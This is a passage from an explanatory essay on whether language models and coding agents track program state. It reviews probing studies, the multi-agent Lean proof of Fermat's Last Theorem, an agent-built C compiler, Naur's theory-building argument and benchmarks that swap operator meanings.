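Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the probability threshold in these tests is arbitrary. To avoid using one, they played chess against 24 small models, choosing legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. The models with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. The attack worked against every model, and against most of them it succeeded almost every time. Against one of the most resistant models, it succeeded in about 35% of games, and in 80% when the game began with 60 random moves.

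When the models trained on larger datasets made an illegal move, a probe could usually recover a board on which that move was also illegal. These models apparently contained the information they needed but didn't use it. The probing experiments on code raised the same possibility.

In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, Chen and Glasserman (2026) ran the compression test on models of a simulated exchange, where the state is the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The models generated valid sequences of trades and orders 95% to 99% of the time but scored 42% to 61% on compression. A simple table of what usually follows each state scored 99.9% on compression, although it could almost never steer the market to a requested state. The models' forecasts also depended on past events that had no bearing on the future, so a trader relying on them would see false patterns.

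A model might learn only as much of the state as its training task requires. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer to predict planetary orbits, and its predictions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999). When they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. In Othello, models that reconstructed a board incorrectly often still got its legal moves right, because they had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they were trained on. A coding model could similarly track enough of a program's state to write a plausible next line but too little to answer other questions about the program.

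### What the tests would look like for programs

For programs, a history would be a code prefix, meaning the lines that have run so far, and a continuation would be the lines that come next. Almost any line is legal Python after any other, so a valid continuation would have to mean one that runs without an error. Assertions, which raise an error if a condition is false, can make this depend on the state. Consider three prefixes:

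```python
# Prefix 1
a = [1]; b = a; b.append(2)

# Prefix 2
a = [1, 2]; b = a

# Prefix 3
a = [1, 2]; b = [1, 2]
```

Prefixes 1 and 2 reach the same state, in which `a` and `b` are two names for one list, so a model should accept the same continuations after both. Prefix 3 creates two separate lists with equal contents, a difference that a model tracking only values would miss. `assert a == [1, 2]` succeeds after all three prefixes, so it doesn't distinguish them. But `b.append(3)` followed by `assert a == [1, 2, 3]` succeeds after prefixes 1 and 2 and fails after prefix 3.

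No published study appears to have run the compression and distinction tests on code models. One obstacle is that the tests assume a finite automaton, whereas programs can have an unlimited number of states. Researchers could still test short prefixes without loops, since an interpreter can check whether two of them reach the same state. Comparing the snapshots that code world models write after each statement wouldn't be enough to establish this, because the snapshots don't record aliasing.

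### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

Arithmetic provides more direct evidence that partial rules can add up to accurate answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four open-weight models, including Llama-3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They found many neurons (individual units of the network) that each respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Their combined effects make the correct answer, 158, the most likely.

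The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. Switching off one type of neuron lowered accuracy on the relevant problems from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. The researchers call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between an algorithm and memorization.

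*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) examined whether three Llama-3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, use the same neurons when a calculation appears as symbols, a word problem or Python code. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 96.9% of multiplications written as code, 75.4% of those written as symbols and 65.3% of those written as word problems, so its answer to the same calculation could depend on the format.

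But a small group of neurons was important in all three formats. Removing it severely damaged the model's arithmetic, while removing the same number of random neurons did little. For addition and subtraction, keeping only a shared group of 100 to 500 neurons in each later layer preserved nearly all of the performance. When the model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

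This is evidence against a version of the shortcut view in which models use unrelated tricks for each format. It isn't evidence of a general algorithm, because the shared neurons implement heuristics, and only 31% of them fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three formats. The repairs also don't prove that the failed run was using the same rules, because activations copied from late in a successful run may carry the answer with them.

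The study provides little evidence about program state, because each code prompt expressed only one operation on two numbers. The model also had to answer in a single token, a limit that coding agents don't have.

### How strong are the replies?

The taxi and Othello models were small and learned from one kind of data, and newer systems have long since replaced the general models in the seating test. The incoherence also comes at least partly from training rather than from a fixed limit of Transformers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a different training objective gave a more accurate map of Manhattan, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports higher compression scores on the taxi data.

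Newer models still lose track of state, however. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can give the complete state of a simple world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. A model that applied the right rules but had an independent 5% chance of error at each event would be right only about 4% of the time after 64, so the decline alone doesn't favor the shortcut view.

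Programmers use heuristics too. They usually assume that a function called `sort_users` sorts users, and can read it line by line if something looks wrong. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) showed in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* that models can similarly combine heuristics with a more general method. They trained a small Transformer on 17-line programs made up of assignments such as `b = 8` and `q = b`, ending with a question about one variable. To answer, the model had to follow a chain of up to four assignments.

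Early in training, the model often answered with a number from the first or second line. Its accuracy was 56% overall but over 90% when the answer was on the first line, so a benchmark containing only programs of that kind would have hidden the problem. Later its accuracy rose above 99.9%. Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, copied the resulting activations, and found that the model had learned to pass values along the chain. It kept its old heuristics and overrode them when necessary. Finding a heuristic in a model therefore doesn't rule out a general mechanism.

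According to Li and colleagues, a world model doesn't have to be complete or produce perfect answers. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that represents a living room as a simplified floor plan. They look for a representation inside the network that corresponds to the world in a simple way and isn't already present in the input data, and they ask whether the network uses it.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) makes this reply much stronger. It finds a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan inside the taxi model trained on random walks. The strange map reconstructed from that model's routes was therefore poor evidence about what it had learned, because a model with the right map can still make mistakes in locating itself or choosing a turn. The finding covers only the random-walk model, which had by far the best scores of the three, so the models trained on shortest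 routes may well have had no such map.

### Telling a flawed world model from a set of shortcuts

Accuracy can't show whether a model has a consistent picture of programs, since a lookup table can get every answer right and a model with a consistent picture can still make mistakes. The pattern of errors is more informative.

| Observation | Flawed world model | Set of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions about one program | wrong answers fit a single mistaken state | answers imply different states |
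| Two prefixes that reach the same state | similar errors after both | errors depend on how the code reached the state |
| Longer runs of familiar code | errors build up gradually | accuracy drops where a pattern stops working |
| Changing the model's internal record of one variable | every answer that depends on the variable changes | only some of those answers change |
| Learning a new task about the same state | one rule works across examples | different examples produce different rules |

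By these standards, the orbit model, the tournament Othello model and the taxi models trained on shortest routes all look like sets of shortcuts. The small model that follows chains of assignments looks more like a world model of a very simple language. The random-walk taxi model shows why a single row isn't enough to judge a model by. Its answers depended on how it had reached an intersection, which suggests shortcuts, but researchers found a map in its internals.

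The most useful experiment for coding models would combine the program tests above with changes to the model's activations. On closed models, researchers can compare answers, try different prefixes or change the rules of the language. These tests can show that a model's answers don't fit any single program state, but not whether its internal representation of the program is wrong or it uses a correct one badly.

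## The case that an agent can rely on running the code

A coding agent can find out whether `b = a` copies a list by running the three lines of the aliasing example and printing `a`, which gives `[1, 2]`. Even if the model had wrongly predicted that assignment copies the list, one command would be enough to reveal the mistake. On the third view, agents can settle most questions about execution this way. The interpreter computes the program's state, the environment stores it, and the model only has to read it.

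In the survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are often good at proposing steps but unreliable at carrying out arithmetic and logic. They conclude that the model should write a program and leave the harness to run it, keep the intermediate states and return the results.

Running the code makes an agent's answers more accurate and more consistent. A model that simulates a long loop can make a mistake at any step and carry it forward, and an interpreter avoids these mistakes. Answers read correctly from a single run can't contradict each other, so an agent can give consistent answers even if its model has no consistent picture of the program.

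### What the model still has to predict

Suppose a shop gives customers their cheapest item free, and its receipts show the total before and after the offer:

```python
def drop_cheapest(prices):
    prices.sort()
    prices.pop(0)
    return prices

def receipt(prices):
    reduced = drop_cheapest(prices)
    return sum(prices), sum(reduced)
```

For items that cost 5, 3 and 8, `receipt` should return 16 and 13. It returns 13 and 13, because `drop_cheapest` removes the item from the list it receives, and `prices` and `reduced` are two names for that list. An agent that receives a complaint about the receipts might work like this:

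| Step | What running the code supplies | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | `receipt([5, 3, 8])` returns `(13, 13)` | which function and input will expose it |
| Find the cause | `prices` is `[5, 3, 8]` before the call to `drop_cheapest` and `[5, 8]` after it | what this implies, namely that the function changes its caller's list |
| Edit the code | with `prices = sorted(prices)` instead of `prices.sort()`, the result is `(16, 13)` | that `sorted` builds a new list |
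| Decide whether to stop | the existing tests pass | what other code relied on the old behavior |

An agent that tried `[0, 8]` first would see the correct answer, `(8, 8)`, and might dismiss the complaint. An agent that misread the cause might make `receipt` add the cheapest item's price back, which would correct the totals but leave `drop_cheapest` unchanged. If the model is wrong about `sorted`, the next run exposes the mistake within seconds.

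A mistake about other code can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose a `checkout` function in another file calls `drop_cheapest(cart)` and ignores the list it returns, relying on `cart` itself to change. After the edit, customers pay for the free item. If no test covers `checkout`, every test still passes. The agent could search the codebase for `drop_cheapest`, but it has to suspect a problem first, and then work out which callers rely on `cart` changing.

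### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The best evidence for the third view comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any integer $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents working under one researcher took 11 days to write a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the Lean, which stated the goal.

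The first attempts failed. The agents "quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively", according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They succeeded after moving to a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prove2Me*.

Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after it is posted. To prove a theorem T, an agent can submit a proof that assumes two smaller statements, A and B, which nobody has proved yet. Lean checks that T follows from A and B. The platform keeps a graph of which statements depend on which, so other agents can see that A and B are still unproved. Another agent can then prove A without reading T. Once A and B have proofs, the platform marks T as proved.

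If the agent working on A misunderstands it and proves something slightly weaker, Lean compares what the agent proved with the posted statement and rejects the proof. Two agents can't build on different versions of A either, because there is only one version and it never changes. The parts therefore fit together even if no agent understands the whole.

The agents made mistakes. One wrote from memory that a constant was 1, then worked out that it was 2. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Lean would have kept a false lemma out of the finished proof whatever the agents believed.

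But Lean can't choose a good lemma to try next, and a failed proof doesn't show that a statement is false. Agents could have wasted days on false statements, so they usually checked each other's statements before anyone worked on them. They also had to decide how to break the theorem into parts. The project shows that an environment can guarantee a consistent result, but it doesn't show that agents with a poor grasp of the mathematics could have reached that result.

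Checking each proof separately could miss some problems, such as circular reasoning, where the proof of A assumes B and the proof of B assumes A. So the team rebuilt the whole proof as a single project and ran two further checking tools on it.

In November, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. They submitted proofs to a shared Git repository, where a grader checked them, and used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier run, so their time isn't directly comparable with that run's. The agents didn't need the specialized platform, but they still kept the state of the project outside any one model's context.

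### Most software has no complete specification

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people intended. A mismatch is unlikely for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and a separate tool confirmed that it matches a reference version. Mismatches can be common elsewhere in mathematics. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to their originals. On Prove2Me, people therefore check a project's main goal, definitions and milestones by hand, and leave the intermediate lemmas to the agents.

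The shop's equivalent of the theorem's statement would be a precise specification of everything the software must do, including what happens when a customer returns the item that made another one free. Hardly anyone writes one, and it would need revising whenever the shop changed its offers. Running the code can't show whether `drop_cheapest` should change its caller's list, because both versions are valid Python programs.

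Programmers mostly rely on tests instead, which specify the correct result for chosen inputs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 relied on tests in early 2026 to write a 100,000-line C compiler that can build the Linux kernel, over two weeks. When the agents first tried to compile the kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then added a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. Even then, some pairs of files failed together although each worked alone.

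Carlini warns that the tests must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the model will solve the wrong problem. C compilers have an unusually large supply of tests, and GCC could provide the correct answer for almost any input. Most companies don't have a second, correct version of their software to compare against.

### When running the code isn't enough

Some commands can't be undone. If a script emails customers or deletes records, the agent has to predict its effects from the code before running it, an ability the third view treats as unnecessary. A sandbox, meaning an isolated environment for running code, removes much of the danger. In the November run, each agent had a sandbox with no internet access, and a classifier checked every command before it ran. One of Carlini's agents accidentally killed its own loop with the command `pkill -9 bash`, which is a good reason to keep such agents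 in a container. But a sandbox doesn't include the real payment provider or customers, so someone still has to judge whether the software will behave the same way outside it.

Running the code can also be slow. A clean build of the August proof takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. Carlini found that agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, and added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so the team covered all the tests, but an agent using this option had to guess how its change affected the tests outside its sample.

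Faults that depend on timing are harder still. Suppose two servers sell tickets, and each checks that a ticket is left before it records a sale. If both check before either records, they sell the last ticket twice. If this happens in one run in 1,000, the chance that 100 test runs all pass is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

It would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Trying every possible order is rarely practical, because two processes of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Adding log messages to find the fault can change the timing and hide it. A programmer can find the fault without running the code by noticing that nothing stops both servers from passing the check, but this requires a picture of how the servers interact.

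### Keeping an explicit record

In a February position paper, *Towards Structured, State-Aware, and Execution-Grounded Reasoning for Software Engineering Agents*, Chen (2026) argued that agents also fail to make good use of the results they read. The paper distinguishes the system state, the actual state of the software, from the agent state, an explicit record of what the agent currently believes about it. Most agents have no such record and rebuild their understanding at every step from a growing conversation. Chen thinks this is why agents contradict their earlier explanations, forget their assumptions and interpret test results without relating them to what they expected. When something goes wrong, they often start over because they can't tell which step was at fault.

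Chen proposes that agents keep a record of their hypotheses, expected behavior and known dependencies, and update it after every action. In the shop example, one entry might record that `drop_cheapest` changes its caller's list, and another that `checkout` relies on this. The edit makes the first entry false, and the agent would find `checkout` through the link between the two entries. The conversation might also contain both facts, but they could be hundreds of tool calls apart.

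The paper reports no experiments on coding agents. The supporting result from Chen's group concerns an assistant that operates mobile phones, and the coding-agent studies the paper cites used models that newer ones have replaced. The Fermat project is probably better evidence, because its early failures were the kind Chen describes and the solution was an explicit record. An open statement on Prove2Me is in effect a hypothesis, stored with links to everything that depends on it. But the November agents managed with a general-purpose database and almost no guidance on how to organize themselves, so stronger models may design such records on their own.

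### Naur's theory of the program

The computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that any record could be enough. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' theory of the program, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and in this sense someone who has a theory of something can explain it, justify it and answer questions about it as well as do it. Programmers with a theory of their program know what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is there, and can see how a new requirement fits in.

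Naur's main example is also a compiler. Group A wrote it, and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the complete code and extensive design notes, and could ask group A for advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that ignored what the existing structure could do, which the documentation discussed at length. Each time, group A spotted the problem immediately and suggested a simple solution within the structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

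This is a serious problem for the third view, because running a program can't distinguish a patch from a good design. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that produce the correct behavior, but only some of them fit the theory. In the shop example, adding the cheapest item's price back on passes the same test as copying the list, but the next person who calls `drop_cheapest` could run into the same bug.

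Agents do produce code like this. By Claude's own count, about two in five theorem statements in the Fermat proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, partly because agents proved each theorem in isolation. Moving the proof to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of its proof files. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code because models often rewrite existing functions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still lists repeating existing code instead of merging it among the problems developers may notice.

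Programmers who apply Naur's argument to agents disagree about whether a model can have a theory. Dave (2025) says no in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, and concludes that models can't replace programmers. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics also thinks that models lack a theory of the program, but adds that the code preserves traces of its builders' theory, which models are extremely good at following.

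In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, written when GPT-5.4 was in use, Goedecke replies that anyone can watch agents build theories. In their logs, agents form a hypothesis about a system, test it and revise it, and they sometimes find a bug before Goedecke does. Goedecke thinks the bigger problem is that they can't keep a theory and must start from scratch every time. About 80% of their output conflicts with Goedecke's understanding of the system, and only about 10% ends up in the work Goedecke submits.

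Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, and said a new team could revive it only by rebuilding the theory. An agent that begins each session with an empty context is always in the new team's position. However, it reads far faster than people do, so it might be able to rebuild a theory from code, notes and tests quickly enough to make up for not keeping one.

Carlini's project is a fair test of this idea. It took nearly 2,000 sessions, and each agent started in a fresh container with no memory of earlier work. The agents had instructions to keep detailed READMEs and progress files, and when stuck they often kept lists of failed approaches. With these and the tests, they built a compiler that can compile many large programs. But near the end, new features and fixes frequently broke existing features, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining limitations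 but did not fully succeed. This looks like the decay that Naur described, but Opus 4.6 may simply have reached the limit of its ability.

Notes, tests and re-reading also have different weaknesses. An outdated note misleads the next agent without warning, while an outdated test usually fails, which makes the problem easy to notice. The code is never out of date, but it often doesn't show why it was written that way. A test that checks the total at `checkout` would have caught the bad edit to `drop_cheapest`, however little the agent remembered. But someone would only think to write that test if they knew that `checkout` depends on `drop_cheapest`, or at least that the free item matters there.

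## Do models follow the language rules they are given or the ones they remember?

An interpreter always applies the rules of its own language, so an agent that runs code doesn't have to know them. To see what a model does with rules, researchers take the interpreter away, change what some familiar symbols mean, put the new rules in the prompt and ask for the result. Suppose `+` and `-` exchange meanings in a small C-like language:

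```c
x = (5 - 3);
y = (x - 1);
```

Under the new rules `5 - 3` is 8, so `x` ends as 8 and `y` as 9. A model that instead applies the usual C rules from memory will answer 2 and 1.

### Swapped names in Python

A Python program can swap the names of built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, calling `len` prints a value and calling `print` returns a length. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used lines like this to test the models of the time. They took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put a line above each that swapped two of the built-in functions it used. Then they compared the probability a model gave to the original function body, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a correct version with the two names exchanged.

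Every model always gave the wrong version the higher probability. In some families, including GPT-3, the gap grew with model size. The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked for the correct one. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Guessing would have given 50%, so these models were systematically choosing the version that matched the usual meaning.

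The chat results are the stronger evidence, because the other models were trained to predict what people write. People hardly ever write `len(x)` to print something, so a model could give ordinary code a high probability even if it could work out what the swap does.

A model can also fail because it didn't understand the new rule, or because it understood the rule but couldn't apply it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) separated these causes in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by adding a much easier question under the same rule. One of their 11 tasks used ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1, and the easy questions for that task were simple list lookups. Across the tasks, GPT-4 usually passed the easy questions but still did worse on the full task under the new rule than under the usual one. It was also better at adding in bases 8 and 16, which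 programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, so familiarity evidently mattered.

### A language with all its rules written out

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents PLSemanticsBench, the most thorough test of this kind. Its language, C\*, has integer variables, arithmetic, comparisons, `if`, `while` and a few other commands. The prompt contains a complete set of formal rules for the language.

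One version of the rules uses small-step operational semantics, in which each rule has its conditions above a line and the step it allows below. In the swapped language, the example needs these two rules:

$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 \;\texttt{-}\; v_2,\ \sigma\rangle \to v_3} \qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma' = \sigma[x \mapsto v]}{\langle x \;\texttt{=}\; v,\ \sigma\rangle \to \langle \epsilon,\ \sigma'\rangle}$$

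Here $\sigma$ is the program state. The left rule replaces `-` between two numbers with their sum. The plus sign above the line is ordinary addition, while the minus sign below it is a symbol in the program. The right rule stores a value in a variable, which gives a new state $\sigma'$, and $\epsilon$ means that nothing is left to run. A further rule lets the right-hand side of an assignment take its step before anything is stored. The first line of the example then runs like this:

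$$\langle x = (5 - 3),\ \{x \mapsto 0\}\rangle \to \langle x = 8,\ \{x \mapsto 0\}\rangle \to \langle \epsilon,\ \{x \mapsto 8\}\rangle$$

C\* has 78 small-step rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues also defined the language in the K framework, which needs only 36 rules because it handles many intermediate steps automatically.

The researchers then changed the language in two ways. The swapped version exchanges `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". The unknown-symbol version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. The rules in the prompt define what each letter does.

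| Program set | Programs | Median lines | Median steps when run | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 162 | 19 | 20 | adapted by hand from C++ solutions to coding problems |
| LLM-translated | 165 | 106 | 180 | contest solutions that a Qwen model translated from C++ |
| Fuzzer-generated | 165 | 794 | 190 | random legal code from an automatic generator |

The main task is to predict the final value of every variable in a program, and an answer with even one wrong value counts as a failure. In another task, the model lists the rules that apply to a single statement, which is chosen so that the model has almost no state changes to track. The hardest task is to write the full execution trace, with every rule and every intermediate state.

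Before running these tasks, the researchers checked whether the models could read the notation by asking them to match rules with plain-English descriptions. Each question had five options, and the wrong ones were often similar to the right one. Most of the 11 models scored near 100%, including on the swapped rules, but Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini scored only about 80% to 90% when choosing a small-step rule to fit a description. So most of the later failures didn't come from misreading individual rules. But recognizing a rule is easier than applying one, and Wu and colleagues' easy questions about ThonPy required models to apply one.

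### What happened when the operators changed

These are the results for human-written programs under the small-step rules, as percentages of programs with every final value correct:

| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
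| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The models date from 2024 and 2025. Four of them scored between 98% and 100% under the ordinary rules, but between 7% and 98% when the operators were swapped. QwQ and Gemini would have looked almost equally good on a test in ordinary C.

The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the rules. On the same programs with swapped operators, QwQ scored 7% with the small-step rules but 71% with the K rules, so it could override the operators' usual meanings when the rules were written in K. One possible reason is that K uses `+Int` for ordinary addition, which is hard to confuse with the program's own `+`. But this can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, scoring 63% compared with 41% with the K rules.

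Even Gemini had trouble with longer programs. Swapping the operators lowered its small-step score from 94% to 87% on the LLM-translated programs and from 69% to 39% on the fuzzer-generated ones. GPT-5-mini's score on the fuzzer-generated programs fell from 55% to 17%.

Gemini may still have been applying the rules despite these falls, since it got 71% of the individual variables right in the swapped fuzzer-generated programs. The median program in this set carries out 86 assignments. If errors were independent and each one made the final result wrong, about one extra error per 150 assignments would be enough to cut the score from 69% to 39%. Unknown symbols also lowered the score, to 47%, so unfamiliar rules alone account for much of the drop.

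The swap lowered scores less when models only had to choose the rules for a single statement. The DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B, which had dropped by 92 points on final values, dropped from 47% to 38% on this task. This is weak evidence that the model was using the new meanings, because a model can often find the right rule by matching the symbol in the statement, without working out what that symbol now does.

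No model wrote more than 35% of the full traces correctly, even for the human-written programs, and only four models got any right. Gemini, which scored highest, did slightly better with swapped operators (35%) than with ordinary ones (32%), so memory of ordinary C can't explain why its traces failed.

### Why swapped symbols hurt more than unknown ones

A Caucasian Albanian letter has no familiar meaning in a program, so a model has to use the rules to interpret it. For `5 - 3`, a model can produce the answer it learned in training, and nothing in the line indicates that this answer is wrong under the given rules. The model has to check the rules every time the symbol appears.

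The DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B shows the difference most clearly. It got 77% of the programs right with unknown symbols, which it could hardly have done without using the supplied rules. Its 3% score with swapped operators must therefore be due mostly to the conflict with what it had learned.

Models split each unknown letter into several tokens, which made the programs much longer to process. To test whether this lowered scores, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini other unfamiliar symbols that took one token each. Its score went from 8.4% to 7.0%, so the extra tokens hadn't caused the low score.

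Step-by-step reasoning, also called chain-of-thought, didn't help with swapped operators. Prompting the four models without built-in reasoning to explain their steps raised their small-step scores from 24–33% to 65–77% under ordinary rules, and from 8–19% to 27–48% with unknown symbols. With swapped operators, all four scores fell slightly, to 2–4%.

Reasoning in steps helps a model keep track of a calculation, but it doesn't change what the model takes `-` to mean. If the first step uses the usual meaning and gives "5 - 3 = 2", every later step builds on that wrong result. Reasoning can still help, since GPT-5-mini and Gemini are reasoning models and did far better. But the DeepSeek-distilled models also reason before answering, and they scored 2% or 3% under the small-step rules.

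### Ignoring the rules is different from being inconsistent

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on remembered associations instead of the supplied rules. It is tempting to go further and conclude that these models have no coherent picture of what programs do. The two-line example shows why that doesn't follow. A model could read its two minus signs in four ways:

| First `-` | Second `-` | `x` | `y` | What the answer suggests |
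|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition | addition | 8 | 9 | follows the new rules |
| subtraction | subtraction | 2 | 1 | ignores the new rules and runs ordinary C |
| addition | subtraction | 8 | 7 | changes the meaning partway through |
| subtraction | addition | 2 | 3 | changes the meaning partway through |

The benchmark marks the answers in the last three rows as equally wrong. A model that answers 2 and 1 didn't follow the rule it was given, but its answers are consistent with each other. Only the last two rows are internally inconsistent, because no single meaning of `-` produces both answers in either row.

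The same point applies to the transition function $T$ that a world model of code approximates. If the rules $R$ can change, the function needs them as an input:

$$\sigma_t = T(\sigma_{t-1}, s_t, R)$$

A model could have an excellent $T$ for ordinary C and still ignore $R$. The DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B may be close to this, since it got 84% of the human-written programs right with no rules in the prompt. Falling back on memory is therefore good evidence that a model's knowledge of semantics is inflexible, but only weak evidence that this knowledge consists of shortcuts.

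To find out which kind of failure is common, researchers would need to run each swapped program as ordinary C and count how many of the models' wrong answers match the result, because accuracy scores alone don't distinguish between kinds of failure. In the 2023 identifier-swap study, the wrong option always used the standard meanings, so every error was consistent with them, but the models were choosing between two texts rather than predicting a result.

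The share of variables each model got right in PLSemanticsBench provides some indirect evidence. Even a model that ran ordinary C perfectly would get a low score on variables in the swapped programs, but the score would be well above zero because some variables' final values don't depend on a swapped operator. Eight of the 11 models got fewer than 10% of the swapped programs right under the small-step rules. Under ordinary rules, these eight models' scores on variables ranged from 60% to 100%, depending on the model and whether it reasoned in steps. With swapped operators, their scores were all between 20% and 38%, and QwQ, which had been nearly perfect, did no better than GPT-4o-mini. These scores are about what we would expect if the models were mostly running ordinary C, although models that mixed up the operators' ordinary and swapped meanings could produce similar numbers.

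Following remembered rules instead of the given ones is still a problem for a coding agent, because real code also redefines symbols. In Python, a class can define `+` to subtract. Thimmaiah and colleagues give an example in which `+` applied to objects that hold 10 and 3 produces 7. An agent that assumes `+` adds would have a consistent but wrong picture of that program.

### Predicting errors instead of results

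*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, a September 2026 follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses an easier task called Program Executability Prediction (PrEx). A model only has to decide whether a C\* program runs successfully and, if it doesn't, which rule produces the error. The researchers made five broken copies of each of 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench. The copies contain a division by zero, a modulo (remainder) by zero, an undeclared variable, or a `break` or `continue` outside a loop.

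They tested only open models. These are the results for three of the strongest on human-written programs under the small-step rules, where random answers would score about 18%:

| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning step by step | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, reasoning step by step | 97% | 78% | 68% |

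Swapping operators leaves `break`, `continue`, modulo and variable declarations unchanged, so a model can find most of the errors while reading the program as ordinary C. The score of 71% therefore doesn't show that the model followed the new rules, even though it is much higher than the 3% that the DeepSeek-distilled model got for final values.

Division by zero is the exception. In a swapped program, `3045 / 0` becomes `3045 * 0`, with `*` now meaning division. In ordinary C, this would be a harmless multiplication. Accuracy on this type of error did drop under the swap, which the researchers attribute to a bias toward the standard meaning. Programs that divide by zero make up a sixth of the test, so missing them all would reduce a perfect score to 83%. These misses could therefore account for most of the drop in overall accuracy in all three models. They are the most direct sign in either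 benchmark that models were applying the old meanings, because a model that did so would miss this particular error.

Across all the models, unknown symbols lowered scores on human-written programs more than swapped ones did, with a median drop of 32 points compared with 19. PLSemanticsBench had shown the opposite. The choice of errors probably explains the difference. Two of the five errors involve `break` and `continue`, which the unknown-symbol version replaces but the swapped version does not, and models had particular trouble with these two errors when the keywords were unfamiliar.

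The scoring also makes some models look worse than they are. In one five-line program, the DeepSeek-distilled model correctly identified a modulo by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, and the benchmark counted the answer as wrong.

### Newer models and unfamiliar languages

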